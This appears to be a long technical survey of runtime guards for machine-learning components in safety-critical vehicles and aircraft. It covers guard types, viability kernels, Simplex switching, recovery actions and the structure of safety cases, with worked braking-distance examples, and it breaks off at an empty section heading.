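# Runtime guards for machine-learning systems: monitoring the environment, the model's health and its behaviour

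## What runtime guards are and why learned systems are given them

A runtime guard, or monitor, is a part of an engineered system that checks another part while the system is working and raises an alarm when something is going wrong. The part being checked is called the primary component. In a self-driving car or a drone, it is often a machine-learning component, usually a neural network, that performs a task such as finding obstacles in camera images. After an alarm, the system carries out a recovery action, such as slowing down, switching to another sensor or stopping. The aim is to keep the system inside its permitted region, the set of states in which it may operate, which safety engineers also call the operational envelope or the viability region.

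A guard can make two kinds of error. It can fail to raise an alarm when it should, which is a missed detection, or raise one when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm. Both can hurt people. For example, a false alarm that makes a car brake hard for a shadow endangers the driver behind it.

Runtime guards are much older than machine learning. Reactors, railways and aircraft had them when all their software was conventional. There is now a new reason to use them, because the usual way of showing that software is safe does not work on learned components.

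### Why a trained network resists ordinary verification

The usual way to show that a system is safe depends on understanding how it works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this process for systems such as a flight control computer. Engineers identify the hazards, write requirements that remove or reduce them, and turn the requirements into specifications. They then show that the specifications meet the requirements, that the code meets the specifications, and that any leftover code does no harm. At each step, someone must be able to state why the property holds. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

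A trained network breaks this chain near the start, because nobody writes a specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and the developers hope that the network will also work on similar cases. Engineers therefore have no specification to check the code against, and the weights do not give them reasoning they could examine.

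Bloomfield and Rushby show that more testing is not enough at the highest levels of safety. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century.

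Aircraft software avoids this problem because engineers have other evidence about it. Suppose the conventional argument has made them 95 per cent confident that the software contains no dangerous fault. A statistical method called conservative Bayesian inference then lets failure-free testing support confidence in roughly ten times as many hours of operation as were tested. The first year of service, with few aircraft flying, might need confidence for only 100,000 hours, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and each year's experience then supports confidence in the next. If developers don't understand a network well enough to make the conventional argument, they may also have to test it for longer.

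In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out that good results on a finite test set do not show whether a network has learned a general mechanism or relies on a coincidence in the data.

Mathematical proofs about networks have not yet filled the gap. Researchers most often try to prove robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the output. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that methods that guarantee robustness had scaled only to fairly simple systems, well short of a self-driving car's object detector. More fundamentally, they object that robustness is the wrong property to prove, because a robust network can still consistently mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post.

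A guard is a component that checks whether a property holds for the current input, which is much easier than proving that it holds for every possible input. Bloomfield and Rushby call such checking runtime verification. A guard that compares the distance to the nearest radar echo with the car's stopping distance needs only a little arithmetic. Engineers can specify, verify and test it in the ordinary way, so they can place their trust in this simpler component rather than in the network.

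### Component, guard and recovery

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) built a safety-case template around this arrangement. The safety consultancy Adelard wrote it for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Their example has a sensor that contains a neural network, a set of guards, and a recovery function. The safety claim covers the combination, so the sensor may be fallible as long as the guards detect its errors and the recovery function works. They keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery function because those are the parts in which people need the most confidence.

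A runtime guard is worth building only if the region it permits is both safe and useful, and if engineers can describe that region in terms that are easier to verify than the network. The guard must also detect, early enough to act, that the system is about to leave the region.

If a guard and the component it checks rely on the same camera, low sun can blind both at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes the primary component and its guard fail together. Engineers rate a protective component by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. If two components were each rated at one in ten thousand and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a hundred million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the probabilities this way naive, because some situations are hard for every component that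 meets them. In a safety case, such an objection is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or an inference.

Nuclear power stations are the most complete precedent for runtime guards. An operational control system runs the plant for both efficiency and safety. If the plant drifts, a separate limitation system keeps it within safe limits while it continues to produce power. A shutdown system backs up both. The safety argument relies fully only on the shutdown system, but the limitation system is useful because it makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent.

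Unmanned aircraft offer a precedent closer to machine learning. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269-17, a standard practice for bounding the flight of unmanned aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify fully. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a drone controlled by a learned system, where the drone is safe as long as it stays inside a stated block of airspace, a "geofence". A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave the geofence.

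These precedents make the idea look a little better than it is. An ordinary instrument can measure a drone's position, but a guard for a car on a public road needs the positions of other road users, which the car uses a neural network to find. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish systems whose guards use no machine learning, which they call assuredly guarded, from those whose guards depend on learned perception. A guard that depends on learned perception can check the car's planned movements correctly and still approve an unsafe one because a pedestrian is missing from its map of the surroundings.

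A radar that triggers emergency braking avoids the dependence, but its interventions are crude and it covers only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design modelled on the nuclear ladder. A safety system with its own learned perception handles most problems early and smoothly, and the crude but verifiable brake remains as the last resort. The safety argument then rests on the brake, and the learned layer needs to support only the weaker claim that it makes emergency stops tolerably rare.

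### The three kinds of guard

The division of guards into three kinds comes from TIGARS, a project on the assurance of autonomous vehicles run by Adelard with City University in London, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese company WITZ. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) gives three short definitions, which the Adelard templates repeated almost word for word a year later.

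An environment guard checks whether the primary component can handle the current conditions and inputs. The TIGARS examples of conditions to check for are bad weather and flying upside down. If developers know that a car's obstacle detector misses pedestrians in poor light, a simple light sensor could raise the alarm at dusk. The 2021 templates separate gross differences like this, which one instrument can measure, from subtle ones that show up only when several signals are combined.

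A health guard checks the model's internal state or stability for signs of stress or fault. It may monitor the pattern of activity among the artificial neurons or the use of computing resources, or it may give the model a simple task and compare its answer with one from another instrument. In the car, such a guard could store a record of the neuron activity that normally accompanies a correct detection and raise an alarm when the current activity differs greatly from it.

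A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against stated bounds or rules. If the obstacle detector reports a lorry forty metres ahead in one frame, nothing in the next and the lorry again in the third, something is wrong, because a lorry cannot disappear for a thirtieth of a second. The guard needs no access to the network's internals, but someone must first specify what counts as normal, which Bloomfield and colleagues think is infeasible for many complex behaviours. For example, a speed that is safe in sunshine may be dangerous in rain. The guard also misses erratic outputs that stay within their bounds.

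The line between environment guards and health guards is less clear than their definitions suggest. The templates describe two ways to measure confidence in a network's answer. In the first, the network learns to give a confidence score with each prediction. Low scores turn out to indicate situations unlike those in training, so the authors count this as an environment guard, even though the score comes from the network itself. The second, attribution-based confidence, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, mostly changing the features that mattered most to the answer, and counts how many copies still get that answer. This method doesn't examine the network's internals, but the authors count it as a health guard because it shows how easily the model's answer changes.

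A guard's kind therefore depends mainly on what its alarm is evidence of, and only secondarily on where it takes its signal. Attribution-based confidence and the learned score also fail differently. Attribution-based confidence checks whether the label stays the same across altered copies of the input. If an object's type was absent from the training data, every copy may get the same wrong label, and the check will then report high confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that this measure should only be used together with other guards. They also doubt that the learned score can serve alone, because it comes from the same network as the prediction and is therefore unlikely to be diverse enough. Using these measures is in some tension with their wish to keep machine learning out of guards, especially for subtle problems that a light sensor cannot detect.

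### Four sets that are easy to confuse

Talk of a system "leaving its safe region" can refer to any of four sets.

- **The operational design domain (ODD)** is the set of stated conditions, such as weather, place and speed, for which engineers designed the system.
- **The training distribution** covers inputs of the sort on which the model was trained. An input unlike them is out-of-distribution.
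- **The model scope** is the set of inputs that this particular model gets right. An input on which it gives a wrong or unacceptable answer is out-of-model-scope.
- **The permitted region** contains states of the whole system, where the other three sets contain conditions or inputs.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, show how much the first three can differ. Their primary component is a small object-detection network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They defined the ODD chiefly by a cone of permitted approaches, with limits on the aircraft's distance, path and tilt. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public synthetic training set, about 64 per cent, lay inside the cone. A network trained on the whole set would have been familiar with the rest, even though they were outside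 its ODD. The team removed those images before training.

They then ran the detector on 2,212 new images, and counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed it too loosely or reported one that was not there. Their published rates for the ODD guard give this breakdown of the test images:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 63.9% | 15.6% |
| Outside the ODD | 15.9% | 4.6% |

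Every cell has something in it, and the off-diagonal cells are large. The detector's error rate was similar on both sides of the ODD boundary, at about 20 per cent of the images inside and about 22 per cent of those outside. Part of the reason may be that the guard could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, since the images carried no record of the weather. Still, a guard that perfectly enforces an ODD, the conditions the engineers stated, may do very little about the model's mistakes.

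The permitted region can also differ from the other three sets. A car that has stopped safely off the road in thick fog may be in a permitted state even though it is outside its ODD and its detector cannot interpret the camera image. Conversely, a car might be travelling at 100 km/h along a familiar road on a clear afternoon, with its detector correctly reporting a lorry ten metres ahead. This situation is inside the first three sets but well outside the permitted region, and no check on the camera image or the network's health would reveal that.

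### Other ways of dividing the field

Dario and colleagues base their three-way split on these sets. ODD monitors check stated conditions, usually by fixed rules and often with extra sensors. Out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs that the model is making an error. To separate the last two, they limit out-of-distribution monitors to examining the input and data about it. They class any monitor that uses the network's internal activity or output as an out-of-model-scope monitor, because an anomaly there could come from either a strange input or an error in how the model processes it.

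The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides monitoring a third way in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. One anticipated objective is that the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Another is that it should be able to monitor whether its outputs stay within their performance limits, and a third is that it should be able to monitor the level of confidence in those outputs. The table shows roughly where the same check falls under each scheme.

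| What the guard checks | Kind of guard | Class of monitor | Aviation objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, position and other stated conditions | Environment | ODD | Inputs |
| Likeness of the input to the training data | Environment | Out-of-distribution | Inputs |
| A confidence score that the network has learned to give | Environment | Out-of-model-scope | Confidence |
| Activity inside the network | Health | Out-of-model-scope | None of the three |
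| Stability of the answer under small changes to the input | Health | Out-of-model-scope | Confidence |
| Size, position and continuity of reported objects | Behaviour | Out-of-model-scope | Outputs |

The schemes agree most closely on input checks, where Dario and colleagues in effect split the environment guard in two. This split is useful because engineers can verify a rule about altitude far more easily than a statistical test of how unusual a picture is. TIGARS separates health guards from behaviour guards, but Dario and colleagues put health guards and those behaviour guards that check the network's own output in a single out-of-model-scope class. Their three classes cover only inputs that could make the model fail, so they exclude behaviour guards on the whole vehicle, such as one that compares speed with the gap ahead.

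The gap in the table's last column is open to dispute. Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford, read EASA's guidance as naming three targets for monitoring, which would roughly match the three kinds of guard: the input, the output and the model's internal "situation representation". But they draw the third target from objectives on human factors, and EASA's objectives for monitoring do not include checking a network's internal state. The case for health guards in aviation therefore relies on an interpretation of the guidance. EASA has since begun turning guidance into rules. A public consultation opened on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

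Valentin and colleagues call an input "out-of-model-scope" when the network's internal representation lacks the features, such as runway edges and threshold markings, on which its predictions normally rely. Dario and colleagues apply the term to any input that the model gets wrong. The two definitions can classify the same picture differently. Valentin's network locates the corners of a runway that may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. If the network picks up every runway feature but misplaces a corner by three pixels, the picture is in scope under Valentin's definition and out of scope under Dario's.

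## The permitted region and the recovery action: when a guard must raise the alarm

The permitted region has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car one metre from a wall may be undamaged but already certain to hit it, so an alarm then is too late. To decide when the guard should raise the alarm, engineers need to know which states the recovery action will still work from.

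### Constraint sets and viability kernels

Engineers begin with the conditions that must hold at every moment, such as "the car has not touched the wall". The states that meet these conditions form the constraint set, K. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on guards that can override a controller, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in K, but no brakes could stop it before it hits the wall.

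Viability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how a system can stay within constraints. It defines the viability kernel of K as the set of states in K from which some available control can keep the system in K forever. A control is available if the real brakes, engines or motors can produce it. A system outside the kernel may not have failed yet, but "failure can no longer be avoided" (*Safe Value Functions*, 2021).

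A car moving at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If the wall is at least that far away, the state is in the kernel. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

Most systems have no such formula. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), a paper on controlling a vehicle's orientation, uses a stricter definition in which the control must work against every disturbance within stated bounds. It adds that the exact kernel is often hard to compute. When it is, engineers look for a smaller set in which a known controller always keeps the system. Every such set lies inside the kernel, so the approximation is safe, but it excludes some states that the kernel would allow.

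The kernel can also be empty. In that case no permitted control can meet the safety requirement, as *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) points out for automatic anaesthetic dosing. Adding a guard does not help, so the designers have to change the requirement or the equipment.

A guard has to base its alarm on the recoverable set, the states from which the installed recovery controller can save the system. The kernel also includes states from which only some other control could save it. For example, if the controller brakes in a straight line, it cannot save the system from a state where only swerving would help, even though that state is in the kernel. Engineers should therefore not put the alarm at the kernel's edge, even when they know where it is.

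The guard must also raise the alarm before the state reaches the edge of the recoverable set. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a paper on learned controllers for mobile networks, describes a trigger set inside the recoverable set, which is itself inside the set of safe states. The guard raises the alarm when the state leaves the trigger set. The state keeps changing until the recovery takes effect, so the trigger set must be small enough that even the worst possible change in that time leaves the state inside the recoverable set.

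The delay includes the time it takes for the sensor to take a reading, the guard to process it, the system to switch controllers, and the brakes or motors to respond. If a guard needs ten successive readings to work out the state, its result describes the state as it was nine readings ago. Al-Eryani notes that tuning the guard to give fewer false alarms uses up the same margin, because the state then has to be closer to the edge of the permitted region before the alarm goes off.

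### A car in fog

For example, a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), whose recovery action is to brake at 5 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop once it starts braking. If half a second passes between the moment an obstacle comes within the detector's range and the moment the brakes take hold, the car travels another 10 metres, so it needs 50 metres in all. For any speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *a*, the distance needed is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

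Now suppose fog cuts the distance at which the detector reliably finds obstacles to 45 metres. The car has left its permitted region, even though the road is empty, the detector has made no mistake and the car is in the middle of its lane. A stopped lorry could be just out of range, and the car would then start braking with 35 metres left and hit the lorry at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

Slowing to about 18.8 m/s restores the margin. At that speed the car travels 9.4 metres during the delay and 35.3 metres while braking, a total of 44.7 metres. The table shows how the result depends on the delay and the brakes.

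| | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest speed if detection reaches 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| Delay 0.5 s, braking at 5 m/s² | 50 m | 18.8 m/s |
| Delay 0.25 s, braking at 5 m/s² | 45 m | 20.0 m/s |
| Delay 0.5 s, braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road | 60 m | 17.0 m/s |

Halving the delay would let the car keep its original speed. A wet road, which is fairly likely in fog, lowers the safe speed by another 1.8 m/s. A guard that measures the fog but calculates braking for a dry road would permit too high a speed on a wet one.

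An environment guard suits this alarm best. A behaviour guard that compares the car's speed with the gap ahead cannot measure that gap until the lorry comes into range, and by then the car cannot stop in time. The environment guard should also act before the detection range falls to 50 metres. Near 20 m/s, each extra metre per second of speed adds about 4.5 metres to the distance needed to stop. If the fog shortens the detection range by two metres every second, the car can therefore stay within its permitted region by slowing gently, at less than 0.5 m/s². If the fog bank has a sharp edge, the car would spend about three quarters of a second outside the region even with full braking, including half a second of delay.

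Some designers measure the margin in seconds instead of metres. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the system tracks how much longer its current guarantee will hold. It starts the fallback once the remaining time is no longer than the interval between checks, because the next check might come too late. The designers must show beforehand that the fallback is safe from every state in which it can start.

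### Whether a usable region exists

According to the Adelard templates of Bloomfield and colleagues, a guard is worthwhile if a safe, useful and easily verified region exists and the system can detect that it is leaving that region and respond.

The car in fog does fairly well on the first question. Driving at 18.8 m/s is still useful, whereas a region that contained only parked cars would be safe but useless. The rule for the stopping distance is one line of arithmetic, which engineers can verify completely. The weak point is the figure of 45 metres. An instrument can measure how thick the fog is, but only tests of the neural network can show how far it reliably detects a lorry in fog of that thickness. The guard's rule therefore still depends on a claim about the network. It is a much smaller claim than "the network always detects lorries", and engineers can choose a cautious figure, but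 they can't avoid making the claim.

The second question is about speed as much as accuracy. One possible defeater listed in the templates is that a guard sometimes takes too long to complete its checks. A check that normally takes a twentieth of a second but occasionally takes half a second would double the car's delay on those occasions and increase the distance it needs from 50 to nearly 60 metres. The margin has to cover the slow cases, so the templates suggest simpler guards and an alert when a guard falls behind.

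Engineers can describe the permitted region in two ways. They can calculate it in advance and have the guard look up whether the current state is inside. Or they can leave the boundary undefined and have the guard simulate the recovery action, many times a second, from the state the system is about to enter. That state passes if the simulated recovery breaks no constraint and ends somewhere known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that calculating the region in advance saves computing time during operation but becomes intractable for complex systems. Simulation handles complex systems and changing surroundings better. But its predictions become less accurate the longer the recovery takes, so it works best for short recoveries.

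Even with a good region, a guard can miss erratic outputs that stay inside it. A learned component may produce such outputs after a very small change in its input. Suppose the lorry is 45 metres ahead, but the detector reports 60 metres, then 85, then 55. At 20 m/s the car needs a gap of 50 metres, so every report passes the check, although no lorry moves like that and the car is already too close.

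A larger safety margin would not reliably solve this, because the reports could jump by more than any margin. The system needs another source of information about where the lorry ought to be. The templates discuss one approach, predictive processing, in which the vehicle keeps a model of its surroundings and compares each sensor's output with what the model predicts. A single sensor that disagrees with the prediction is probably wrong, but if many disagree, the world has probably changed. The model can also leave a question open, such as whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, until the sensors settle it or the vehicle has to take an action that is safe in both cases, such as braking. Common-cause failures limit this approach too, since every learned sensor may miss an object that was absent from all the training data.

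### What the system does after an alarm

The templates list four types of recovery action, and the choice depends on how serious the problem is and how quickly the system must respond.

The mildest recovery action is course correction, in which the recovery function briefly overrides the vehicle's control algorithm, for instance to steer it back towards the middle of its lane. In degraded operation, the system continues with less speed or capability, like the car that slows to 18.8 m/s in fog or one that switches to radar when its camera fails. Halting temporarily puts the system into a safe state, chosen in advance, from which it can resume. Aborting ends the task, and the system either returns to its starting point or enters a safe failure state from which it cannot resume by itself.

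All of these get harder if every sensor fails. The templates propose an "eyes closed" strategy for that case, and a simple version is to slow down and stop. It relies on the last data the car received before its sensors failed. From 20 m/s, with the same half-second delay, a blind stop takes 4.5 seconds and 50 metres. In that time a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers nearly seven metres, enough to get from the pavement into the car's path. The last good picture of the road must therefore show 50 metres that are clear and that nobody else could reach before the car has stopped. The car has to meet this condition the whole time its sensors are working, because it can't check after they fail.

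A timely alarm helps little if the recovery action is weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated drives that failed despite a guard. In every one, the fallback had started but could not put the car back on course to complete its mission. Better detection would have done little for those drives unless the alarm also came earlier.

### Switching to a simpler controller

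The standard way to join a guard to a recovery action is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance primary controller, often a learned one, normally runs the system. A simpler backup controller is always ready, and a decision module chooses between them. At each step, the module predicts the state that the primary controller's next command would produce. The command goes through only if the backup could recover from that state. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while the current state is still recoverable.

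The safety argument is by induction. If the system is in a recoverable state, either the next command leads to another recoverable state or the backup takes over and keeps the system safe. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore never leaves the recoverable set. The main attraction of Simplex is that this argument requires no assumptions about the learned controller. It does depend on the module having the true state, predicting the next one correctly and switching in time.

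Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, apply the idea to a car turning left across oncoming traffic. A neural network controls the throttle, and an emergency-braking rule takes over when the car would otherwise collide with an oncoming vehicle. They write that the safe action should apply only when the rule finds a collision "inevitable". This must mean inevitable without braking, because if braking could not prevent the collision, the car would already be outside the viability kernel. They also penalise the network during training whenever the braking rule intervenes, so it learns to stay away from the boundary.

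The learned controller's freedom depends on how well engineers know the recoverable set. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) work with a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path on a pavement. A backup controller that can rescue the robot on a gentle bend may fail on a tight one. A single region valid for every bend would therefore be small, and the robot would keep switching to the backup unnecessarily. The team instead calculates a separate region for each range of curvature in advance. During operation, the decision module uses only the regions for bends the robot could meet while recovering. The team also gives the robot several backup controllers, and the learned controller keeps control as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted state.

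*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee only for the recovery. It defines a tube of states around the path that the recovery controller would follow. If the system switches to recovery anywhere inside the tube, its distance from the path shrinks in proportion to e^(−γ*t*), where γ is the rate of recovery. If wind or errors in the model push the system away with a strength of at most δ, the distance settles at no more than δ/γ, so a tube of radius *r* still contains the system as long as δ is at most γ*r*. In the paper's simulated drone flights, γ was 0.14 per second, so a deviation took about five seconds to halve. The learned controller may take any action inside the tube, and the system calculates the latest time at which it can still switch to recovery.

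Simplex is abrupt. A car whose only intervention is full braking, for example, will be unpleasant to ride in. A safety filter instead changes the primary controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system in its permitted region. Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters eliminate chatter, the rapid flipping between commands, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the filters' faults, because small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly switch the safety constraint on and off. Both may be right about different conditions, since the theory behind the smoothness assumes a well-behaved model, and noisy measurements on a real robot could still cause chatter.

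### Handing control back

The system also needs a rule for ending the recovery. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, the primary controller regains control as soon as the alarm condition clears. The two controllers can then alternate, with the backup moving the system just inside the boundary and the primary pushing it out again, which wears out the motors and brakes. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition holds. The condition may be a fixed time, a particular state or a human operator's decision that the problem is over.

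In Jäger and colleagues' robot, the learned controller regains control only when the robot is well inside an inner region where the backup is known to be stable. A single number, *V*, measures how far the robot is from its ideal position and heading. The inner region contains all states in which *V* is at most *c*, and control returns when *V* has fallen to α*c*, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. Using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it is called hysteresis. For the car in fog, the guard could slow the car when the detection range drops below 55 metres and let it speed up again only when the range rises above 65. With a single threshold, patchy fog would make the car speed up and slow down every few seconds.

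None of this shows that the original problem has gone away. A learned controller that left the region because of a fault may leave it again moments after regaining control. A position well inside the region gives the backup room to step in again, but only a diagnosis or a person can establish whether the controller is fit to continue.

### When the alarm comes too readily

The templates advise against making the trigger set very small, because recovery actions would then run so often that people lose confidence in the system's stability, and the learned component would have too little freedom to be worth having. They also list "overzealous guards" as a cause of unsafe behaviour in the wider system. An attacker could also exploit such a guard by feeding the system inputs that push a confidence score out of its allowed range and force the system into a degraded state.

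The designers of a guard for fighter aircraft quantified what counts as intervening too early. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". They put preventing collisions last because pilots could turn the system off, and it would then prevent none. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

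In a 1995 study to find the right moment, pilots dived towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers measured each of these recoveries by the time still available, where zero means that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. The designers counted a recovery as free of nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would have acted by then. The guard therefore has a 1.5-second window, which must also cover errors in the terrain map and the predicted flight path. For low flying, the pilot can choose a mode with smaller buffers, but it gives less protection.

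The window exists because an alert pilot would pull up a little before the last possible moment. Other systems may have no such window. If a car must brake before its passengers and the drivers behind it would find braking reasonable, no threshold will satisfy everyone. The designers then have to reduce the delay, find a gentler recovery or make the car drive more slowly. How often a given threshold produces false alarms and missed detections is a question of probability.

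### When the system cannot stop

A car, or a drone that can land vertically, can usually finish its recovery by coming to rest. A fixed-wing aeroplane falls if it stops, so its recovery has to end in a movement it can safely keep up. Hobbs and colleagues give circling in clear air as the usual example. They use the term "backup set" for the states in which a recovery may end. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can take the system from there to the backup set without breaking a constraint.

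A spacecraft that must stay at least a distance *R* from a satellite it is inspecting can use a coasting orbit as its backup set. With its engines off and the right starting velocity, it follows an ellipse around the satellite that is twice as long as it is wide, and its closest approach is half the ellipse's width. If that distance is at least *R*, the spacecraft can coast indefinitely without using fuel, at least under the tutorial's simplified equations. An aeroplane flying in circles burns fuel, so its backup set keeps it safe only temporarily, and its recovery plan must also include a place to land.

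A vehicle that cannot stop has no time to wait for a new plan, so one solution is to make sure that it always has one ready. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes safety filters that certify a command by checking that there is a feasible backup trajectory to a backup set, which the system can stay in. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the system stores the last trajectory that passed the check, the planner that proposes new ones doesn't need to be reliable. If the planner fails to find a new trajectory, the vehicle follows the stored one to the backup set. Even a neural network could propose the trajectories, as long as a trustworthy check examines each one.

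Aircraft recoveries also have their own conditions. The F-16's pull-up needs enough airspeed, so when the aircraft is too slow, the system does not attempt it and warns the pilot that this protection is unavailable. The system also stays off during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, and during mid-air refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision with the tanker.

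## The safety argument for each guard: claims, evidence and expert doubts

Once designers have chosen a permitted region, a guard and a recovery action, they have to convince a regulator or a customer that the combination is safe. The Adelard templates of Bloomfield and colleagues are patterns for making that case, written in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the guard detects thick fog". Evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Engineers draw all of these as a tree with the most important claim at the top.

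### The claim tree

For a guarded sensor, the top claim is that the combination of sensor, guards and recovery function has the safety property the vehicle needs. Three smaller claims support it: that the sensor, which contains the neural network, performs as well as its developers say; that the guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region; and that the recovery action brings it back.

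A side claim has to explain why those three are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues find the shape of the tree unremarkable and place the important reasoning in this side claim. In the example of the car in fog, engineers may have shown correctly how far the detector sees in fog, that the fog sensor is reliable and that the car brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry test track. The car could still hit a lorry on a wet road, because the engineers wrongly assumed that claims established under different conditions would hold at the same moment.

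The side claim also has to cover common-cause failures, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask for an analysis of how separate the sensor and the guard are, both in what they do and in how they are built.

Even accurate claims about a system's parts may not combine into a sound safety argument. A 2021 paper gave examples of what developers could plausibly claim for the technology of the time. One was that a tracking system identifies 80 per cent of the pedestrians who are visible for at least a second, and another was that adding a guard based on satellite positioning cuts false detections of traffic lights by 80 per cent. The second figure covers only lights that do not exist. It does not measure how often the detector misses a real red light, which is probably the greater danger.

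Safety engineers often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space. Bloomfield and colleagues do too, but they say a real application would need to state and justify each one.

The claim about the guards then divides into one claim each for the environment, health and behaviour guards. Each needs its own argument that the guard is feasible, that its requirements are right and that the developers have built it correctly. The environment branch is the most developed. It has one claim about gross differences in the surroundings and another about subtle differences, with a time limit for detecting either. A side claim justifies the rule for combining measurements, which is hard to get right because sensors can report at different rates. If a fog sensor reports once a second and a light sensor thirty times a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s could combine fog and light readings taken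 up to 20 metres apart.

### The evidence for each guard

Design documents, specifications and test reports can show that developers built the guard they intended. Developers need separate evidence to show that the guard catches the problem it is meant to catch, and the authors expect different evidence for different guards.

The safety argument is easiest to make for an environment guard that detects gross differences. For example, a photocell that stops a drone from flying in poor light has a sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable readings. In a form of type testing, engineers can put a sample on a test bench, vary the light and record when it responds. This test does not show whether the boundary is in the right place, which depends on how much light the drone's neural network needs.

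Guards for subtle changes in the environment, and most health guards, rely on a statistical measure such as a confidence score. For these, the paper calls for tests backed up by simulation and trials of the system. Some measures come with a mathematical proof, but every such proof rests on assumptions, and the paper calls for evidence that these hold in operation. For example, conformal prediction, a method that attaches an error rate to a model's answers, normally assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the data used to calibrate it. This kind of guard is meant to detect changes in the inputs, so the proof may no longer apply when the guard is needed.

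The test data for such a guard probably have to be more diverse than the model's validation data, and there may have to be more of them. A validation set consists mostly of inputs that the model is supposed to handle, while the guard also has to recognise inputs that it isn't. Engineers must then translate the score into a statement about safety. A threshold of 0.6 means little until someone has measured how often the detector is wrong when its score is above 0.6.

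The bounds for a behaviour guard can come from the system's requirements or from simulation. They are easiest to justify for a whole vehicle, whose speed and position obey known physics. The raw output of a neural network can jump after a tiny change in the input, so engineers find its normal range much harder to define. Bloomfield and colleagues still see some use in monitoring this output, because a persistent skew may reveal that the training data did not match the real world or that the model has become stale. A detector that reports twice as many cyclists as it did last year should probably go back to its developers, but no single report from it would justify an emergency stop.

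Simulation helps with all three guards because engineers can stage a crash without hurting anyone and repeat it exactly. Its weakness is realism, since a guard that detects simulated fog may miss real fog if the droplets scatter light differently. Trials on real roads have real inputs, but engineers can't control the weather and can seldom reproduce an event to find out what went wrong.

The templates give the recovery action much less space. It runs on conventional software, which engineers can specify and check against the specification with established methods. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore call the required property "R" and leave that branch of the tree undeveloped. This is reasonable for the software but less convincing for the recovery as a whole, because a program may brake exactly as specified on a road where braking is the wrong response. The required property has to include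 success in the conditions that set off the alarm, and the evidence for that has to come from vehicle tests.

### Doubts from the expert workshops

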